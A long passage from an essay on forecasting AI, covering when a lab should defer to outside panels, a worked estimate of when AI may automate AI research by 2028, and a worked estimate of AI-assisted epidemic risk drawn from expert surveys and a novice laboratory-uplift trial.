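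The finding about who was optimistic is probably the most useful one for AI. OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 is a project deadline, and Google's staff did worst at forecasting those. To get an honest estimate of whether it will meet such a deadline, a lab should ask engineers who understand the work but belong to another team.

The comparison has two limits. Google's staff were predicting whether they would meet ordinary business goals within three months, and employees' bias could differ when the question is whether their product is dangerous. Every trader was also an employee, so the markets show that a company can make better use of what its staff know, but not how well outsiders would have done.

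Managers may also not want to hear unwelcome forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases, at different companies, in which senior managers had an internal prediction market shut down or limited after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known disaster.

### Why "we know more" needs checking

People give too little weight to advice even when they have no special knowledge. In experiments published in 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimates, and let them revise their answers. In experiments of this kind, people typically move about 30% of the way towards the advice.

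If the two sources' errors are unrelated, moving 30% of the way toward an adviser's estimate is right only when the adviser's errors are about 1.5 times as large as your own. Sometimes they are, but two people advising each other can't both have the larger errors, and each tends to adjust as if the other did.

Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that people favor their own estimates over an adviser's because they know all the reasons for their own and few or none of the adviser's. This should worry labs in particular, because their staff can list a dozen internal results behind their own estimate but see only a number from the panel. The lab's estimate would seem better supported to them even if those results were worthless. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people lose trust in an adviser more easily than they gain it. A lab that saw a panel get mathematics tests badly wrong may ignore its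 forecasts about unemployment, where its record is much better.

In 2009, Soll and Richard Larrick found that the 30% figure is an average of two habits. People often split the difference between the two answers, but they also often pick one, usually their own, and ignore the other. Most participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

Picking one estimate instead of combining the two increases expected error. Suppose two people are equally accurate, their errors are unrelated, and each alone has an expected squared error of 1. Always averaging their estimates reduces this to 0.50, and always moving 30% of the way toward the other person's estimate gives 0.58, which is only slightly worse. Someone who averages 60% of the time and keeps their own estimate 40% of the time also moves 30% of the way on average, but their expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 1 =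 0.70.

A lab that keeps its own risk estimate instead of adopting an outside panel's should be able to explain what it knows that the panel doesn't, and why that information would change the panel's forecast.

### A rule for deferring

The rule below turns Elga's idea into a procedure. It assumes that both sources have answered the same question and that the analyst has corrected each for any well-measured bias.

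1. Before anyone looks up the outside forecast, write down the in-house estimate and the date.
2. List the private evidence behind it. Cross out anything the panel could have guessed. Panellists already assume that labs have unreleased models somewhat better than the public ones, so learning that this is true shouldn't move them.
3. Estimate how many times more likely the remaining evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Call this number k. Multiplying the panel's odds by k gives the forecast it would probably make if it saw the evidence.
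4. Divide the in-house odds by the panel's odds and call the result r. The share of the disagreement that the private evidence explains, measured in log-odds, is log k / log r.

If private evidence explains more than three-quarters of the gap between a lab's estimate and the outside panel's, the lab should keep its own estimate, because the panel would nearly agree with it after seeing that evidence. If the share is below a quarter, the lab should defer to the panel. The two then disagree mainly because they interpret public evidence differently, and good panels exist to interpret public evidence. If the share is in between, the lab should average the two estimates with equal weights. It should also average, rather than defer, if the panel has done badly on questions of that type.

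Here are three invented cases:

| | In-house | Panel | r | k | Panel after seeing the evidence | Share explained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test | 90% | 30% | 21 | 20 | 90% | 98% | Keep 90% |
| Customer service | 60% | 15% | 8.5 | 3 | 35% | 51% | Average: 34% to 37.5% |
| Unemployment | 40% | 4% | 16 | 1.3 | 5% | 9% | Defer: 4% |

**Keeping the in-house estimate.** A lab and an outside panel are forecasting whether any public AI model will score at least 90% on a certain coding test by the end of March. The lab has a model that scored 93% in three separate runs, and it plans to release the model in February. The panel knows neither fact. Allowing for a delayed release or a fault in its testing, the lab judges this evidence 20 times more likely if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Updating the panel's odds of 3:7 on this evidence gives 60:7, or about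 90%. The lab should keep its estimate because the private evidence explains the whole difference between the two forecasts, and averaging would only give weight to a forecast made without that evidence.

**Averaging.** The lab considers whether AI will handle most customer-service calls at large American companies by the end of 2028. It has confidential results from five companies that tried its system, four of which are expanding it. These results are real evidence, but companies that volunteer for a trial are likely to be keener than the rest, so the lab sets k at 3. That would move the panel from 15% to 35%, about halfway to the lab's own forecast. The panel may also know things about employers and regulation that the lab doesn't, so the lab should average the two forecasts.

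The last question is whether US unemployment will exceed 10% at any time before 2030. The lab's staff say 40% because their new model does so well on tests of office work. The panel says 4%, but it already expects strong models. The two estimates differ because the staff and the panel disagree about how quickly employers will replace people, which the lab's tests don't measure. A k of 1.3 for the test results seems generous, and it would raise the panel's estimate only to 5%. The lab should plan on either 4% or 5%, since the difference is too small to matter.

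The cut-offs of a quarter and three-quarters are judgement calls. The lab could in principle use the forecast that the panel would make after seeing the evidence instead, but that forecast depends on k, which is usually a guess. In the customer-service case, halving k to 1.5 lowers the share explained to 19%, and doubling it to 6 raises the share to 84%, so one reasonable analyst would defer and another would keep the in-house estimate. When the evidence can't settle which analyst is right, it is sensible to use the average of the in-house and panel forecasts.

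The choice of k can also reintroduce wishful thinking, because a team that believes its own evidence will expect it to persuade everyone else. Google's markets are a reason to ask knowledgeable colleagues from other teams to choose k, without telling them the in-house estimate. Better still, the lab could measure k by having two or three outside forecasters sign a confidentiality agreement, give a probability, read the evidence and then give another. If their odds triple, k is about 3. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 shows that labs can share such material with outsiders when they want to.

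An official outside the lab can apply the same rule by asking the lab what evidence lies behind its number and how far that evidence would shift a neutral forecaster's estimate. If the lab won't describe the evidence even in general terms, the official has no basis for a k much above 1, and the rule favours the panel.

### Recording two numbers

One objection to deferring is that an organisation stops producing information that others need. If ten labs with different private evidence all adopt the panel's 15% estimate, someone who collects their forecasts will see ten sources agree but learn nothing about that evidence.

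The objection is right about what labs should publish, but it doesn't show that they should act on worse estimates. A lab can record two estimates. Its *independent view* is what it estimated before looking at anyone else's forecast. Its *final view* is the probability it will act on after applying the rule. In the unemployment case, the lab would report an independent view of 40% and a final view of 4%, with a sentence explaining why they differ. The panel can then consider the lab's reasons for 40% while the lab plans around 4%.

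Saying openly which number is in-house and which comes from outside also makes deferring less embarrassing. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, another LessWrong post, ranks original work highest but treats deferring as respectable as long as people admit to it. It ranks deferring while pretending otherwise as the worst choice, which is what a lab does when it presents a panel's forecast as the result of internal analysis.

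Staff may put little effort into an independent view if they expect the panel's number to replace it. The lab can address this by scoring the independent views separately and giving credit for accuracy, whichever number it uses.

A lab can also use those scores to check the rule, by running Romer and Romer's regression on its own record. It has to use its independent views, because its final views already include the panel's forecast. Suppose the right in-house weight is one half and the lab has always used that weight. With independent views, the slope will be about 0.5. With final views, the gap between lab and panel is half as large, so the slope will be about 1, and the lab could wrongly conclude that it had never needed the panel.

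## Worked case: when AI will automate AI research

The question here is how likely it is that, by the end of 2028, a leading lab's AI systems will be able to do its research without human researchers. Clark's 60% is close to an answer. Most outside forecasts are about similar but different events, so readers have to compare the criteria before they compare the forecasts.

### What would count

1. Event: a leading lab could dismiss everyone who does AI research or engineering there, and its models would still improve at least 95% as fast as before.
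2. Resolution criteria: outside reviewers with access to the lab's internal data decide. Unreleased models count, and the lab doesn't have to dismiss anyone.
3. Deadline: 31 December 2028.
4. Condition: no government or lab deliberately slows AI development.

The 95% comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where Ryan Greenblatt counts research as fully automated if dismissing all the people would slow it by only about 5%. Greenblatt also forecasts an easier milestone called parity, when a lab would do better to dismiss its people than to return to 2020's AI. In March 2026, Greenblatt gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and full automation about 26%.

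The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" milestone covers only software engineering. Its "superhuman AI researcher" milestone is closer to the automation of AI research. A company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The company's own researchers might still be useful at that point, so this milestone is also easier to reach than full automation.

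### Forecasts made before November 2026

Lab leaders have said the most about timing, but their claims are the least specific. Along with Clark's forecast and OpenAI's target of March 2028, there is Anthropic's official prediction that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, tries to make it precise enough to test, and argues that it probably won't come true.

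Greenblatt's 26% was nearly double an earlier estimate of 15%, mainly because AI had done months of human work on some software tasks whose results it can check easily. Greenblatt put the time horizon for such tasks at about 20 times the figure for METR's test suite. But when Greenblatt set an AI to improve something already well optimised, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, and spent most of its time on small tweaks instead of finding better ideas. Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from matching the top experts' research judgement.

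In LEAP's fourth survey, in late 2025, experts forecast indicators related to the subject, such as scores on hard programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon beat the median forecast for 2026 and matched the one for the end of 2030 (33%), according to the Forecasting Research Institute, although a reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems. LEAP's AGI forecast, roughly 20% by 2039, implies a low chance for 2028, but AGI is a much broader event than the automation of AI research.

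The closest thing to a panel on research automation is a pilot that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran in August 2025 with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The forecasts were about *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms. For example, effective compute quadruples when a model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

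Both groups then answered again on the assumption that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose from 20% to 20.5%, and the superforecasters' rose from 8% to 18%. The gap fell from 12 points to 2.5, so most of the disagreement was about whether AI would beat researchers at such projects. The superforecasters' two medians imply that they gave this a probability of at most 8/18, or 44%. The calculation is only approximate because it uses medians of small groups.

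The pilot's event has stricter criteria than the one in this section. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must start by the beginning of 2027, so a lab that automated its research in mid-2028 would probably be too late to count. Some superforecasters also doubted that progress would triple even if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The 8% and 20% are therefore probably too low for this section's question.

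### What METR measured in November

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest tests of public models on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. In METR's original chart, the length of task that the best models could complete had doubled every four months, and the update added much longer tasks. In January, when the record task length was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that the record was about 12 hours by March, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra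 already considered the January forecast much too conservative. At one doubling every four months, 12 hours in March would become 24 by July.

These tasks have answers that a computer can check, but METR also tried tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, Newsroom America reports, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A lab without human researchers would need AI that can decide what is worth studying, so these failures matter more for predicting when AI will automate AI research than another doubling of the time horizon.

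METR, by contrast, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. Growth in computing power couldn't explain the faster pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other labs' models.

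This surprised people who follow the subject for a living. Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He thinks outsiders should have believed the labs' warnings sooner.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a far larger speedup for researchers. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers need a speedup of four to nine times (2² to 3²). Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's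 staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

The tenfold figure depends on an assumed formula. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, weighting labour and experiments equally implies that labour must speed up 6.3 times. If labour matters more, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the required speedup is 3.7 times. AI could speed up the work tenfold by doing nine-tenths of it instantly while people did the rest at their old pace. It might still be far from working alone, because the remaining tenth could include the judgement that models lack.

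In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. Only the first conclusion bears on the question here.

### How the AI Futures model produces dates

The AI Futures Project uses trends like these to forecast dates. Its August 2026 model has three ways of estimating the capability level at which an automated coder would exist, and each forecaster assigns their own weights to them.

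The original method extrapolates METR's time horizon to the length an automated coder would need. Starting from 12 hours in March 2026 and doubling every four months, the horizon would reach one working year (2,000 hours) in about August 2028, and ten working years a little over a year later. As the AI Futures Project admits, nobody knows which length is right, or whether any finite length is. People also disagree about how much the doublings will speed up.

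The project's preferred method uses coding speedup, meaning how many times faster AI makes a lab's software engineers. A speedup of 1 is no help at all, so the model tracks the speedup minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a speedup of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The tracked quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives:

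| Speedup now | Doubling time | Speedup needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The 1.04 comes from METR's second experiment with developers and is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those answers imply a doubling every two months, but the project used a longer time because the second survey covered Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the usual trend. The first survey also covered only heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. If staff always overestimate their speedup by the same proportion, the doubling time is not greatly distorted, but a change in who answers could distort it.

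A reader of the update raised the more basic objection that a speedup measures how much faster people work with AI, while an automated coder has to work without people. If one essential step still needs a person, AI alone produces nothing, however large the speedup.

The third method uses revenue to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The ECI has been rising by about 15 points a year, but the forecasters expect revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. They guess how much the leading company would be earning when the automated coder arrives. For illustration, growth from $65 billion in September 2026 to $1 trillion at sixfold a year would take ln(15.4)/ln(6) = 1.5 years, until about March 2028.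 If the company would instead be earning $3 trillion, the date moves to autumn 2028.

The three methods are less independent than Kokotajlo suggested when he called it striking that they gave nearly the same date "independently". The same person chose the parameters for each, and the project concedes that its forecasters may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. All three also rely on the same estimates of how fast AI capabilities are growing.

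The forecasters' own conclusions differed much more than the methods did. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland set his date later than the model's, partly to allow for mistakes in the model, an adjustment that had improved an earlier forecast.

After METR published its Anthropic study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone substantially slows development.

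Part of that update comes from keeping only the model's simulated futures that match METR's estimate, which give a median of February 2027. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it relies on a small set of simulations from a model that had just been badly wrong for reasons the forecasters couldn't establish. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

### Progress compared with AI 2027

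In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), coding automation leads to superintelligence within a single year. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. The project team has since graded its own scenario three times.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% they reported in February 2026 by averaging over categories of prediction; averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. By August the project's range was 70–90%. To turn a pace into a date, the project stretches the scenario's schedule, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025. In the scenario, the automated coder arrives 1.75 years after publication, so at 75% of the pace it would arrive after 1.75/0.75 = 2.33 years, in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

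In August, the project estimated that the speedup of AI research was much further behind the scenario than other measures were. By November, it estimated that the speedup was five months ahead. Research can't have accelerated that much in three months, so most of the change must come from better information about Anthropic. Outside estimates of the speedup can evidently be far off, and METR's might be too.

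### Many forecasts, few sources

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues argue that this agreement across "independent" methods strengthens the evidence for earlier dates, but for research automation, many of the sources are clearly not independent.

The original AI Futures model was based on METR's time horizon, which was also one of Greenblatt's reasons for shortening the forecast. Researchers, engineers and businesspeople have "posted and reposted to death" the time horizon chart, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a forecasting model by a METR researcher, but that model is a simplified version of the AI Futures model. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt in estimating a five-month doubling time.

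Since November, much of the discussion has relied on one study, METR's Anthropic report. It was the biggest single influence on the AI Futures Project's update, and it prompted Davidson's. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) also draws on AI's progress in mathematics, but the METR report is the first evidence in the essay. Readers of the public report can't check most of the evidence behind it because of Anthropic's redactions.

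The AI researcher Ege Erdil still disagreed three weeks after the study came out. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But an intelligence explosion is harder to achieve than automated research, which would normally have to come first, so Erdil's probability for the question here should be at least about 20%, which is high for a sceptic.

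### Do interest rates contain a forecast?

Financial markets might offer evidence that doesn't depend on METR. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that investors who expected transformative AI would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon. By their argument, if long-term real rates don't rise, investors don't expect either outcome.

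A standard formula gives the real interest rate as r = δ + θg. Here δ is people's impatience (including any yearly risk of death), g is the growth in consumption they expect, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. With δ = 1%, θ = 1 and expected growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If expected growth rose to 10%, the rate would be 11%.

A moderate chance of such growth would have a surprisingly small effect on interest rates. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth jumps to 10% in two years and stays there. A safe bond that pays an inflation-adjusted $1 in ten years is worth 74 cents today if growth stays normal and 39 cents if it jumps. Its price today is 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 39 = 67 cents, which implies a yearly rate of 4% instead of 3%. Government borrowing or the cost of building data centres could easily move rates by as much in either direction.

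Other objections apply even to a large movement in interest rates. A lab could automate its research in 2028 and have little effect on consumption for years. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which lowers rates. Investors may also have relied on the same charts as everyone else, or may not have looked at them. Interest rates are better evidence about economic growth than about what happens inside a lab, so the calculation below gives them no weight.

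### A combined probability

| Source | Date | Forecast | Figure used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | 60% or more: AI research with no humans | 60% |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | 65% |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | 26%: full automation | 26%, then adjusted for age |
| Erdil | November 2026 | About 20%: AI better than any expert | 20% |
| METR pilot | August 2025 | 20% and 8%: progress three times as fast | 14%, then adjusted for age |

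The 65% is based on the assumption that "likely in 2027" means about a 75% chance by the end of 2028. Multiplying that by 26/30, the ratio of Greenblatt's two forecasts, allows for the stricter event and gives 65%. The 14% is the average of the pilot's two groups.

Two of the outside forecasts, Greenblatt's and the pilot's, are older than METR's study and need adjusting. Doubling their odds raises Greenblatt's figure to 41% and the pilot's to 25%. The factor of two is a guess, but the pilot's superforecasters multiplied their odds by 2.5 when they imagined an impressive result. Clark's forecast stays as it is because lab leaders have tended to predict dates that were too early.

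Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project share so much evidence that they form one group, with an average of 53%. Averaging that with Erdil's 20% and the pilot's 25% gives an outside estimate of 33%. Clark's forecast relies on public information, which would normally be a reason to defer to the outside estimate. But outside panels have a poor record on AI capabilities, so under the rule in the previous section, Clark's forecast and the outside estimate get equal weight, which gives 46%.

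The table below varies the assumptions, using the Bates and Granger weights:

| Whose errors are larger? | No adjustment for age | Odds doubled | Odds quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, by 1.5 times (ρ = 0.6) | 58% | 58% | 59% |
| Outside, by 1.5 times (ρ = 0) | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| Neither (any ρ) | 43% | 46% | 50% |
| The lab's, by 1.5 times (ρ = 0) | 37% | 41% | 46% |
| The lab's, by 1.5 times (ρ = 0.6) | 29% | 34% | 42% |

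The result depends most on who is assumed to be more accurate. With the odds doubled, it ranges from 34% to 58% depending on that assumption. Changing ρ moves the result by at most about seven points in that column, as does adjusting for age when the weights are equal.

Grouping the sources also matters. If an analyst instead counted every outside source separately and added Cotra, Davidson and Patel as if each had said 65%, the outside estimate would rise from 33% to 49%, mostly because of one METR report.

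All these figures apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. An official who sees a 15% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent automation by the end of 2028 should multiply the 46% probability by 0.85, which gives 39%.

The most useful new evidence would be the result that the pilot's forecasters imagined. Researchers could give AI systems and human teams the same open-ended, month-long projects, let each choose what to investigate, and have judges score the work without knowing who did it. A clear win for the AI systems would remove the sceptics' best evidence, that models lack judgement. If the AI systems were still producing nothing useful at the end of 2027, Clark's 60% would be hard to defend. To settle the question, a lab would have to let its AI systems run a research programme for several months with no human researchers, and compare their progress with that of its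 ordinary teams.

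## Worked case: the risk of an epidemic caused with AI help

For AI to help cause an epidemic, a model has to provide enough knowledge, its advice has to work in a real laboratory, its safeguards have to fail, and somebody has to want to do harm. No single organisation knows most about all four. A lab can test its own models, an intelligence agency may have evidence about people's intentions, and biosecurity experts can judge how likely a released disease would be to spread. If an analyst averages a lab's overall estimate with a panel's, the lab's views on terrorism get as much weight as its test results. The analyst can avoid this by estimating each part separately and relying mainly on whoever knows that part best.

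### What experts forecast in 2025

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

The researchers then described 13 capabilities that AI might gain by early 2026 and asked how each would change the forecast. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why experiments go wrong. If AI could do that, the median expert's forecast rose fivefold, to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

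Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that AI had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it matched the top virologists. According to METR (2026), o3 beat 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialities. AI Digest's forecasters made the same kind of mistake about OpenAI's weapons rating.

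The experts in the study also estimated the effect of safeguards, but under the different assumption that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk in that case was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove almost 90% of the added risk.

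### Replacing one input

If p is the chance that AI meets the condition about virologists, the overall risk is:

p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × 0.3%

Someone who expects AI to reach that level around 2030 might give it a 10% chance of doing so by early 2026. Test results might later raise that to 95%, leaving 5% for the chance that the test was faulty.

- At 10%: 0.10 × 1.5% + 0.90 × 0.3% = 0.42%
- At 95%: 0.95 × 1.5% + 0.05 × 0.3% = 1.44%

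The estimated risk more than triples when the analyst replaces only the experts' outdated guess about AI. Their judgement about epidemics, including how dangerous such an AI would be, stays the same.

Averaging the overall estimates can't give each part the weight it deserves. Suppose a lab has the test results and also believes, on no particular evidence, that an AI this good would raise the yearly risk to 5%. Its overall estimate is 4.8%, and averaging that with the panel's 0.42% gives 2.6%. The lab's 95% probability that the AI is this good deserves nearly all the weight on that question, but its 5% estimate of the resulting risk deserves very little. Combining the lab's 95% with the panel's 1.5% estimate of that risk gives 1.44% again.

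The formula is slightly wrong because it treats the median expert's 0.3% as the risk without an AI that meets the condition, when it was a forecast of the overall risk and already includes some chance of such an AI. If that chance was 10%, the risk without such an AI must be (0.3% − 0.15%) / 0.9, or about 0.17%. Using 0.17% lowers the first result from 0.42% to 0.3%, which matches the median expert's forecast. It lowers the second only from 1.44% to 1.43%, so the approximation hardly matters once AI has almost certainly met the condition.

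The 1.5% is a bigger worry because it applies only if an AI that passes the test is as useful to an attacker as the experts imagined. Suppose they thought such an AI had a 60% chance of really helping novices in a laboratory, and put the risk at 2.3% if it did and 0.3% if it didn't. That gives 0.6 × 2.3% + 0.4 × 0.3% = 1.5%. If better evidence then lowers the 60% to 20%, the estimated risk falls to 0.7%, even though the AI's test results haven't changed.

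### From exam questions to the laboratory

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate on written biology problems as those without it.

Laboratory work is different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

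The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

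So few people completed the core tasks, the trial's main measure, that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completion. The pooled estimate is more informative, and it makes a fourfold improvement like the one on written problems unlikely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing written and laboratory results directly, because they measure different things. An analyst should therefore estimate exam performance and practical help separately.

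The trial may overstate or understate the risk. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, which an attacker would have to obtain. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and they used models from mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with the models and found that, in addition to the participants' lack of hands-on skill, the models had often given wrong advice, including serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect.

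### How forecasters did on the trial

Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
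| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups' forecasts were too high, the virologists' most of all. The virologists' figures imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4, while the superforecasters' figures imply that it would double the rate. The virologists' main mistake seems to have been overestimating how often novices succeed, rather than how much AI helps them. The groups are small, so the superforecasters' greater accuracy could be due to chance.

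Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology exam, then overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. An analyst who responded to the first error by raising every forecast about AI and biology would have made the second error larger.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and reconsidered the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

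The original 0.3% is surprisingly low, because these forecasters gave it after o3 had matched the top virologists, when the calculation above would put the risk at about 1.4%. Their event was also broader than the one in the 2025 study, since it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. They were mostly different people from the forecasters in that study, and some may not have known about o3's result. Still, a gap of almost five times suggests that the 1.5% was too high for the AI that arrived.

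Parry and colleagues also asked what forecasters would think if someone repeated the trial with newer models:

| Novices who succeed with AI | Median risk of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

These answers lie almost on a straight line, with each extra ten percentage points of success adding about 0.2 percentage points of risk. An analyst can use this line to turn the next trial's result into a risk estimate. If 15% of novices succeeded, for example, the risk would be about 0.5%. The line also suggests that at 5% success, about two-thirds of the risk would come from trained people, governments or accidents rather than from novices using AI.

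For now, any success rate for current models is a guess. After seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one, which would put the risk at around 0.3% to 0.4%. Those forecasts may be too low. The forecasters had just overestimated AI's usefulness and may have overcorrected, and they hadn't seen the evidence that newer models have stopped making some of the old mistakes. If 17% of novices now succeeded, which is the internet-only rate multiplied by the top of the pooled range, the risk would be a little over 0.5%.

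A figure between 0.3% and 0.5% is a better starting point than 1.44%, because help in a laboratory is more relevant to the risk than an exam score. But the trial included only novices, and AI may help trained biologists more because they can recognise bad advice, so the higher estimate can't be ruled out.

### Righetti's model and its reviewers

Luca Righetti took the splitting much further. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only attacks by individuals or very small groups and multiplies estimates of six things:

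1. how many people have the means to attempt an attack
2. what share of them could do the laboratory work
3. what share would avoid being stopped
4. what share would try in a given year
5. how often an attack would become an epidemic
6. how many people would die

The first five give a yearly risk of 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then supposes that AI gives useful help with planning and raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work. Without new safeguards, the risk rises to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%.

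In the novice trial, the AI group did 1.4 points worse than the other group, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from ten points worse to seven points better. The models of mid-2025 had therefore probably not crossed that ten-point threshold.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates:

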